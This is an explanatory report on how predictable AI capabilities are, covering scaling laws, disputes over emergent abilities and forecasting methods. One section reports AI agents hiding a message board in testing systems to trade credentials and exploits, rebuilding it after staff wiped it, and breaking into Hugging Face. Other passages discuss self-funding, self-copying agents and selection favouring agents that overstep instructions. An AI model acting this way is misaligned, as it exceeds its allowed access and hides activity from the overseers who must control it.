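# How predictable new AI capabilities are, and whether surprising agents speed up deployment

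## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Developers can forecast some properties of an artificial intelligence (AI) model before they build it, but they discover others only afterwards. They can forecast fairly precisely how much better a larger model will be at predicting text. They know much less about which specific tasks it will be able to do, and even less about what it will do when given a goal, tools and time. Since about 2023, programmers have been turning models into AI agents by giving them a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and letting them take many steps on their own. Agents sometimes do things that nobody asked them to do, including breaking into another company's computers.

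Some observers infer that surprises of this sort make powerful AI spread faster. In the strongest form of the argument, AI models gain abilities that nobody foresaw, and agents built on those models then act in ways that nobody foresaw either. Some of these acts bring the agents more money, computing power, credentials or access. These gains, or the attention the episode attracts, give more people access to powerful AI and put it on more machines, sooner than if the same systems had behaved as expected. More copies and more users then lead to more surprises.

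The phrase "sooner than if the same systems had behaved as expected" makes this a claim about cause. AI has spread quickly in years that also brought surprises, but this alone does not show that one caused the other. The argument also has four steps, and someone who gave each a probability of 70 per cent, assuming the steps before it, would have to give all four together about 24 per cent. But not every step is necessary, since an agent can attract attention without taking anything, and it can take something without having any new ability.

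### What developers can forecast

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Loss is the model's average error at this task. The error on each piece is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.30 for one tenth.

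A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of past models, that relates loss to the computation, data or number of parameters used in training. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe the fit as remarkably close over several orders of magnitude. The formula is a power law, so multiplying the input by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Developers have to raise all three inputs together, because a shortage of one limits the gain from the others. The loss cannot fall for ever, because text is never wholly predictable.

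People buy models for downstream tasks, such as translating a letter or finding a fault in a program, not for their loss. According to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, models that predict text better also tend to do better at many tasks, but progress on any single task is less smooth than the fall in loss. Forecasters also can't predict progress on a task that nobody has thought to measure.

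### New abilities and unexpected behaviour

An emergent capability is an ability that is absent or near chance in smaller or earlier models, is present in larger or later ones, and would not have been predicted from the earlier scores. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent right and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent. Under the definition by Jason Wei and colleagues, which *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the most widely used, larger models have the ability, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. Whether such jumps are real or result from how testers score the answers is a separate dispute.

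The word "emergent" also has looser uses, which cause confusion. In the study of complex systems, it describes behaviour that is hard to work out from a system's parts, like that of an ant colony. CSET points out that everything a neural network can do is emergent in that sense, because programmers write the learning procedure rather than the abilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the word to strategies that designers did not anticipate, explicitly without assuming an abrupt change in capability. A news story about an agent's "emergent behaviour" may therefore not be describing a new ability.

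Unexpected behaviour is something a system does that its developer or user neither asked for nor foresaw. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter, and so may put things in the wrong cabinets or under the table. The paper collects 26 real cases from the work of more than 100 researchers, including 16 newly documented ones told by the scientists involved, and concludes that such behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. These anecdotes show that unexpected behaviour takes many forms, but not how often it happens, because nobody counted the times systems did as expected.

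Some of these surprises were welcome. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line of the board, where players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth, and the move helped win the game. Other surprises come from incompetence. Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, asked an early agent to reserve a certain book at a certain library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Their report treats agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency when its goals and surroundings are more complex, when it does more of its own planning and revising, and when it acts more directly instead of only giving advice as a chatbot would. Each of these also gives the system more opportunity to act in ways no one specified.

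An agent can surprise people using only abilities that everyone knew it had. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), OpenAI's agents found that they could leave messages for later agents inside the company's testing systems, and used the messages as a board for exchanging credentials and ways of exploiting software. Staff dealing with a server outage wiped the board without knowing it existed, but the agents had another within two days. The agents' later break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face took real hacking skill, but the board required only the ability to write and read notes. It did not require a hidden purpose either. Scientific American, reporting on similar incidents, observes that agents can do damage with no agenda of their own if they have a broad enough goal and access to the real world. It cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell,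 who traces the behaviour to machine learning's long history of unintended shortcuts.

A model can also gain a new ability without doing anything unexpected, as when it suddenly becomes able to add and does so when its user asks. Knowing exactly what the next model will be able to do would therefore not be enough to predict what agents built on it will do. An agent's misconduct is also not evidence that its abilities came as a surprise.

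"Deployment" means putting a model to use. It is internal when a developer's own engineers have an unreleased model write their code, and external when customers or the public use a model, as when a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website. "Spread" means growth in the number of people, firms and machines running powerful AI. If a dentist's practice starts using an agent to handle its bookings, AI has spread by one firm. An agent that rented a server and started a copy of itself there would also add to the spread, even though nobody decided to deploy it.

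### Predictability as the accelerator

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic link the pace of AI development to predictability. GPT-3 cost an estimated several million dollars to train. About ten years before their paper, a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its day, on a single desktop computer for a few thousand dollars. An institution spending millions wants to know what it will get, and scaling laws provide an estimate in advance. In the paper's phrase, they "de-risk" the investment, because a known sum buys a roughly known improvement, while most speculative research has an open-ended cost and an uncertain return. Developers also use scaling laws to divide a fixed budget between model size and data, to check whether a design change still helps in large models, and to detect bugs, since something has probably gone wrong if a larger model does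 no better than a smaller one.

Such a forecast can discourage investment as well as encourage it, as one of the paper's experiments shows. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of increasing size a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and had them predict how that person would rate another film on a scale from 1 to 5. The typical error fell steadily from 1.06 with the smallest model to 0.94 with the largest. Using each film's average rating as the prediction gave an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system reached 0.82. Ganguli and colleagues extended the trend and found that a language model would need about 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system, which made the project a poor investment for years to come.

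"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" also argues that scaling curves don't reveal everything a model can do. Particular skills can appear abruptly, and because the range of possible prompts and answers is open-ended, an ability can go unnoticed until somebody happens to ask for it. As an example, the paper describes a test in which a model with 52 billion parameters predicted which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task nobody had set out to build it for and a use the paper opposes. The model was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent of a commercial risk score, and its errors, like those of that score, fell more heavily on Black defendants.

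They compared smooth overall progress to the seasons, and erratic progress in particular skills to the weather on a given day, which is harder to predict. It is less clear how often particular skills jump suddenly. They had the impression that such jumps affect a minority of tasks but are not "especially rare", and they called for a systematic study.

On this account, predictable improvement attracts investment and speeds development, while the unpredictable details make the consequences of deployment hard to foresee. This competes with the claim that surprises speed the spread of AI, because it implies that AI would have spread fast even if no agent had ever surprised anyone. The two explanations overlap in one respect, since Ganguli and colleagues say that impressive outputs and predictable performance together drive development. They differ on whether an ability has to be surprising to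 attract investment, or whether a useful ability that people expected would attract it just as well.

The paper's evidence on pace does not settle this question. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, organisations in Israel, China, South Korea, Britain and the United States announced a burst of models on a similar scale. Ganguli and colleagues read the burst as a sign of strong economic and prestige incentives. It is equally consistent with developers trusting their scaling laws and with developers copying GPT-3 because it surprised them.

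### Who defends which step

No single author seems to have defended the whole argument, from unforeseen abilities to the faster spread of AI. Writers defend parts of it, generally while addressing other questions, and together they suggest three ways surprising agents could speed that spread.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an agent that earns money online, spends it on computing power and starts more copies of itself on rented machines. Megan Kinniment and colleagues had already set out to measure whether agents could make money and turn it into more computing power in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that there is still little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. Their scenario does not depend on surprise, since a developer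 might release a self-funding agent on purpose, for profit. Jack Clark, in *Into the mist*, a February 2026 essay prompted by a social network for agents, asks what will happen once agents have a currency to trade in. He expects agents built on good enough open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to multiply as far as the supply of computing power allows. Clark was one of Ganguli's co-authors, but he does not combine the two arguments.

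Surprising agents might instead speed up deployment through attention and imitation. An agent's unplanned feat makes news, and people try the product, invest in it or build their own version. CIP's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* describes a similar case, in which someone launched a cryptocurrency token in response to posts by the experimental agent Truth Terminal. People supply the resources in such cases, so the agent doesn't need to take any.

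In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competitive pressure among developers will weaken safety measures and leave something like natural selection to determine which agents survive and gain influence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets out the conditions for selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants propagate faster than others. If an agent that oversteps its instructions also gets more done, its developer gains customers and rivals copy the design. This argument is about which systems multiply, so it doesn't depend on new abilities being unforeseen.

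People still do most of the selecting. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that, at least at first, humans will decide which systems receive computing resources and so which lineages grow. The biologists and computer scientists who warn of "evolvable AI" distinguish "breeder" settings, which humans control, from open "ecosystem" settings. Rana and Singh (2026) find this distinction useful in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. In a breeder setting, people can discard an agent whose surprises are a nuisance. There is disagreement about how near the open setting is. Boudry, a critic of the warning, accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but thinks those who warn of it have overstated how close it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack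 of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off protective measures. This principle can justify preparing for the threat without showing that it is close.

Surprise can also slow the spread of AI. A developer whose agent does something alarming may postpone the release, restrict the model to a few customers or remove some of its tools, and regulators and buyers may grow wary. Ganguli and colleagues list safety problems among the barriers to deployment, along with cost and the lack of agreed standards. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) concludes from their work that abilities that surprise a model's designers make it harder to deploy and govern. These delays mainly affect external deployment, because a company can keep a model from its customers while its own staff run more copies of it than before.

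## Why smooth improvement can produce sudden jumps in test scores

Much of the evidence that language models gain abilities suddenly dates from 2020 to 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gathered it from other researchers' papers, looking for scores that stay near chance as models grow and then rise well above it. The paper's main evidence was eight tasks tried on five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The testers used few-shot prompting, putting a few solved examples in the prompt and giving the model no further training for the task.

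The table gives the model size at which some of these abilities appeared. Its last two rows are techniques that helped only above a certain size. Wei and colleagues also counted these techniques as emergent.

| Ability or technique | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
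| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects with four options per question | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where false answers are tempting (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing out reasoning steps before answering a maths problem | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
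| Training on intermediate results, for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

A flat curve can be misread, as happened with the Word in Context test. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. PaLM, a much larger Google model of the same general design, later scored well above chance. Wei and colleagues warned against treating the model size at which an ability appears as fixed, because better training data might produce the same ability in a smaller model.

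### Scoring whole answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of these jumps come from the way testers score the answers. A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose it gets each token right with probability p and the answer is L tokens long. If its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. For an answer of ten tokens:

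| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Loss per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 percentage points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25. A tester who gives marks only for perfect answers will therefore see almost no improvement for a long time and then rapid gains, even though counting wrong tokens would show steady progress throughout.

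GPT-3's scores of under 1, 8 and 80 per cent on three-digit addition look less abrupt when converted to accuracy per digit. If every answer had four digits and the errors were independent, those scores would correspond to getting each digit right under 32, about 53 and about 95 per cent of the time. This is only an illustration, since Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors within an answer are not independent.

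Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 per cent will get nothing right on a 100-question test about nine times in ten, so the tester will probably conclude that it lacks the ability. Gaps between model sizes also exaggerate the effect. For their own tests, Schaeffer and colleagues could use only four GPT-3 models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, and the tests did not include GPT-3's 13-billion-parameter version.

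They tested the explanation on those four models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they gave marks only for perfect answers, scores on the longer answers jumped. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote many more test questions. On this larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy rose with model size and fell with answer length roughly as p^L implies.

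Most other models were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results for those models from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of the 39 scoring rules in use there ever showed a jump. Over 92 per cent of the jumps in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two rules, one requiring an exact match with the correct answer and the other requiring the model to rate the correct option highest. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules. The researchers add that searching hundreds of tasks, dozens of scoring rules and about ten model families could turn up some jumps by chance.

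Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. One group of networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the same networks appeared to gain the skill suddenly. Another group classified handwritten characters, and its steady improvement became a jump when a network scored only if it got several characters in a row right. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one created every jump in the language models.

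In an interview with Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer put the conclusion more strongly than the paper does, saying that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper says that "some" claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves open the possibility that language models can have emergent abilities.

### Why the jump can still matter

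People often have no use for an answer that is nearly right. If one digit of a ten-digit account number is wrong, the payment goes to the wrong account or fails. If each digit were a token, a model with a p of 0.80 would get about one account number in nine right, and a model with a p of 0.95 would get three in five. The first model would be useless and the second might be worth using with a check on its output, even if p rose smoothly from one to the other. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best scoring rule arguably depends on what people want, and that they know of no study of whether human judgement has its own thresholds.

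Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the measurement argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. They thought this showed that scores could mask progress, but did not reveal the model size at which scores would rise sharply. They also pointed out that several of their tasks are multiple choice, so there are no partly correct answers for the scoring to ignore. Quanta Magazine reported similar reservations from other scientists, who thought the Stanford work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

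A smooth curve helps forecasters only if they have it before the jump. They have to choose the task, measure p in small models, extend the trend, and know how long the answers will be. A small percentage error in p becomes roughly L times as large in p^L. A forecaster who predicts a p of 0.90 when the actual value is 0.95 is off by 5 percentage points on single tokens and by 25 on ten-token answers.

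Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as sharp and unpredictable, and their experiments mostly concern the unpredictability. The sharp rise is real for someone who needs completely correct answers. The smooth curve underneath means only that someone tracking the right quantity could have predicted the rise.

### Multiple-choice tests

The p^L calculation explains little about a test like MMLU, where the answer can be a single letter. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues attributed jumps on such tests to the all-or-nothing marking of each question. They replaced it with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The jumps disappeared on tasks where LaMDA had seemed to improve suddenly.

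A later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), found a difficulty that the Brier score does not remove. The paper examined five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and measured, at each stage of the scoring, how closely a model's result on a question tracked the computation used to train it.

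Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability the model gives the correct option among everything it could write next. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model gets the mark if the correct option has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct option before rescaling had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90 per cent of questions. After rescaling, only about 40 per cent of questions had a correlation that high. Turning the probabilities into right-or-wrong marks weakened the correlation further.

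Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model spreads probability across the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option, as well as the correct one, on every question.

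A model's score can even fall as its predictions improve. Imagine a small model that assigns a probability of 0.05 to the correct option and 0.03 to each of the three wrong ones, with the rest on text that isn't an option. It gets the mark because the correct option is the most probable of the four. A larger model has learnt what kind of answer the question calls for, and assigns 0.30 to the correct option and 0.35 to a plausible wrong one. Its loss on the correct answer is 1.2, compared with 3.0 for the small model, but it doesn't get the mark. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as computation grows, but that for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions, because a shift between two wrong options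 affects the score only if one of them is close to overtaking the correct one.

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports a case in which loss improved but test scores did not. Across OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, loss on MMLU mathematics questions fell by 31 per cent while accuracy stayed between 19 and 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Marín calls this a ceiling. However, the study is small, with 250 questions and one family of old models, and its results can't show whether accuracy would rise in larger models. Scores on Word in Context also seemed to have reached a ceiling until PaLM exceeded it.

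### A threshold in loss instead of size

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suspected that test scores should be plotted against a model's loss rather than its size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less. Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had beaten the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU despite using less computation, which counts against the view that the ability requires a certain size.

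The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same training text, architecture and method of dividing text into tokens. During training, they saved copies of the three main models, which had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and tested each copy on 12 sets of questions in English and Chinese. When they plotted scores against loss, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model and a large one with equal loss did equally well.

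On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and two versions of a set of maths word problems, one in English and one translated into Chinese. A loss of 2.2 means that the model gives the token that comes next an average probability of about 11 per cent (a geometric mean). Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests have a threshold because they are harder than the other eight.

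Scores climbed gradually past the threshold, so the curve has a bend, not a vertical step. Developers who compare only a few widely spaced model sizes will still see a jump, because one model falls before the bend and the next well beyond it.

Du and colleagues found the same turning point on MMLU and C-Eval when they replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability of the correct option. The Brier score had also been improving before the threshold, but only as far as 0.75, which is the score of a model that knows nothing and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that knows nothing but guesses confidently scores worse. The models had therefore stopped being confidently wrong, but still couldn't tell the correct option from the rest. There might be a similar turning point in some of the smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues reported for LaMDA, but confirming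 this would require checking each curve against the score for uniform guessing.

If a skill appears only once loss falls to a certain threshold, it will also seem to need a certain model size whenever the amount of training text is fixed. Du and colleagues write loss as a floor that no model can get below plus a part that shrinks as a power of model size. The size at which the skill appears then depends very strongly on the loss threshold. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, a threshold 10 per cent closer to the floor needs a model about eight times as large. A forecaster who knew the threshold fairly well could therefore still be wrong about the size by a large factor.

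The figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues checked their general finding against published results for LLaMA and the open research family Pythia, and it largely held. They also say that larger models may bring no further turning points. Their results locate a threshold that some models had already crossed, and by their definition, no one can predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss.

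### Differences between identical training runs

Each of these explanations treats a model of a given size, trained in a given way, as having one definite score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues questioned that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026). A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the order in which it sees the text. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so they can't tell how much the seed affected the result.

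The team began with networks small enough to train hundreds of times. They trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing each answer in reverse order, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped from low to high at a particular size, but the share of networks scoring above 20 per cent rose gradually, as did the average score of those that succeeded.

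Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters by replacing it with the loss on the worst token in each answer. This measure changes smoothly if the loss on every token does. The clusters remained, which is evidence that, on this task, the networks really differed in whether they had learnt the skill.

For larger language models they had to compromise, since training one from scratch dozens of times would cost too much. They took two finished open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this for the smaller model with 80 different seeds at each mixture:

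- With 5 per cent MMLU questions, nearly all the runs of the smaller model scored close to zero.
- With 10 per cent, they split into a cluster near zero and a cluster at 25 per cent or above.
- With more than 20 per cent, all 80 scored around or above 25 per cent.

The larger model reached that level consistently on the 10 per cent mixture, where the smaller model's runs had split into clusters. The clusters also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions, and a statistical test put the chance of such a split at less than one in a thousand if the runs formed a single group. Loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer watching only that figure could not have seen that the runs had turned out differently.

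In the MMLU experiment, most of the gap between the clusters came from whether a model had relearnt to give its answer in the required form. Models that scored near zero were not doing this, so the experiment shows less about knowledge than its name suggests. All the runs also shared the same lower layers, so they were not fully independent.

A third experiment, on English grammar, avoided that problem by training small models from scratch. The models had to turn statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into questions. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary ("does") to the front, while a plausible but wrong rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence ("doesn't"). Both rules gave the right answers on the practice questions, but they gave different answers on the test. Models with three layers scored around 70 per cent and followed neither rule consistently. With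 six layers, most of the 80 runs scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had learnt the wrong rule perfectly.

These results show two effects of network size instead of a single threshold. Below a minimum capacity, no run succeeds. This limit can be sharp. In the addition task, successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Above the minimum, the chance of success rises gradually, and most runs may still fail until the networks are considerably larger. The size at which a developer first sees the ability therefore depends partly on luck.

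Suppose many developers each train one model at each of four increasing sizes, and the chance of success at those sizes is 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent. For about 15 per cent of developers, the ability would be missing at the first size and present at the other three. For 34 per cent it would first appear at the third size and remain at the fourth, and for 23 per cent it would appear only at the fourth. About a quarter would see it appear at one size and be missing at a larger one. The developers would therefore report different thresholds even though their odds were the same. Something similar happened in a counting task, where average accuracy fell and then recovered as Zhao and colleagues widened the networks, although the successful runs kept getting better.

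Chance also affects when a model learns something. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten Pythia models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained from scratch. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. All the models with at least 160 million parameters learnt to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learnt it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely with the random seed. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

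The team traced the change to attention heads, the parts of a model that control which earlier tokens it uses to predict the next one. In one example, one head had started to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. The team took the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model saved just before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier copy had mainly lacked those attention patterns. The models were tiny by current standards, and most of the measurements used a single prompt per task.

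Zhao's clusters seem to conflict with Du's finding that models with equal loss do equally well. Both results may hold because the studies measured different things. Du and colleagues averaged over large exams, which combine many separate skills, and did not repeat runs of the same model with different seeds. Zhao and colleagues looked at narrow skills near the point where a model was about as likely to learn them as not. A model could learn thousands of skills, each suddenly and at a different time, and still have a smooth average loss. Michaud and colleagues have proposed a similar theory, which Schaeffer and colleagues called very interesting in 2023 but did not test.

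### Which jumps each explanation covers

Exact-match scoring best explains sudden jumps on tasks with long answers, such as arithmetic. It is a good explanation when the jump disappears with partial credit or a larger test set, as it did for GPT-3's arithmetic. It doesn't explain skills that also appear suddenly in the probability of a single token, such as the copying that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

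Shifts among the wrong options explain why multiple-choice scores are erratic, and why a model can improve for a long time without scoring higher. They don't by themselves explain why MMLU scores stayed at chance in models of three sizes and then began to rise at the same loss. Explaining that pattern requires something like the threshold Du and colleagues found, which also explains why a well-trained small model can have an ability that an older, larger one lacks. Differences between random seeds explain why an ability can appear at different sizes in model families with similar training, or appear and disappear within a family.

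*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that combining easy and hard questions in one score can also make smooth progress on each group look like a sudden jump in the total. Before calling an ability emergent, it recommends checking whether the jump still appears under a different scoring rule, with a different prompt and when the questions are split by difficulty.

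Some jumps pass such checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that scoring rules account for some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal representations. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism inside the model. Researchers have identified the mechanism for a few simple skills, such as copying, but not for most of the abilities on Wei's list. None of the four explanations can be used to predict where the threshold for an untested ability will lie.

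## Predicting a capability before a model has it

Developers who want to forecast when a model will pass a test have to rely on results from weaker models, which may all score zero if the test is hard. Researchers have looked for earlier signs in series of small models, in the published scores of thousands of existing models, and within single training runs.

### From computation to loss to score

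The standard method has two steps. The developer trains a series of small models and fits a scaling law to their losses, most often in this form:

loss = F + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and F is the floor on loss. The developer adjusts F, a, b, α and β until the formula matches the small models' losses, then puts in N and D for the planned model to get its expected loss. A second curve, usually an S-shape that starts at chance, climbs and levels off, relates loss to test score. The developer uses it to predict the planned model's score from its expected loss.

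This can work for models trained with far more computation if the small models already score above chance. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) cites OpenAI forecasts on such tests for models trained with up to 1,000 times as much computation. If the small models all score near zero, their scores fit a curve that is about to rise steeply just as well as one that stays flat for another thousandfold increase in computation. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics competition. An S-curve fitted to the near-zero scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12 per cent.

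### Counting rare successes

A model that scores zero may still have a small success rate. If it solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, this must fall to 0.05, so a tester needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) attempts. For small q that is about 3/q, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − q) is about −q. Detecting a success rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts. Measuring the rate takes more, because even ten successes are only enough to estimate the rate to within about 30 per cent either way.

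Shengding Hu and colleagues based a forecasting method on this idea in 2024. They had the model attempt each problem until it succeeded, which gives a success rate even where an ordinary test would show zero. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) note that improvement with scale looks gradual on this measure. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the computation of the last, succeed 1 time in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Extending the trend gives 1 in 10 for the next model. A 100-question test with one attempt per question would probably have shown zero, zero and one correct answer.

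The main obstacle is cost. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber range, a test of hacking ability, costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000, so 30,000 attempts would cost $90 million to $150 million. The method also requires a cheap and reliable way to check answers, and it doesn't help with multiple-choice tests, where a model can succeed by guessing.

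### Training weak models on the task

Snell and colleagues found a cheaper signal by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models also stayed at chance until their loss was low enough, as Du and colleagues had found for ordinary prompting. But the turning point came at a higher loss, and so in weaker models, and the more examples the researchers used, the earlier it came. They described the score with a bent line:

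score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

The score stays at B until the loss falls to E, then rises with slope A. The turning point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, m:

E(m) = k(log m)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a weak model on different numbers of examples and fitted both formulas to the results together. They then lowered m to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model should start scoring above chance without fine-tuning. They call the second formula an "emergence law".

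To test it, they used copies saved during the training of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which were at or close to chance on four tests. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed where the turning points really were. All four predictions came within 0.1 nats, a nat being the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms. By leaving out the better copies, Snell and colleagues measured how early a forecast could succeed:

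| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K, a set of maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, on judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, on everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

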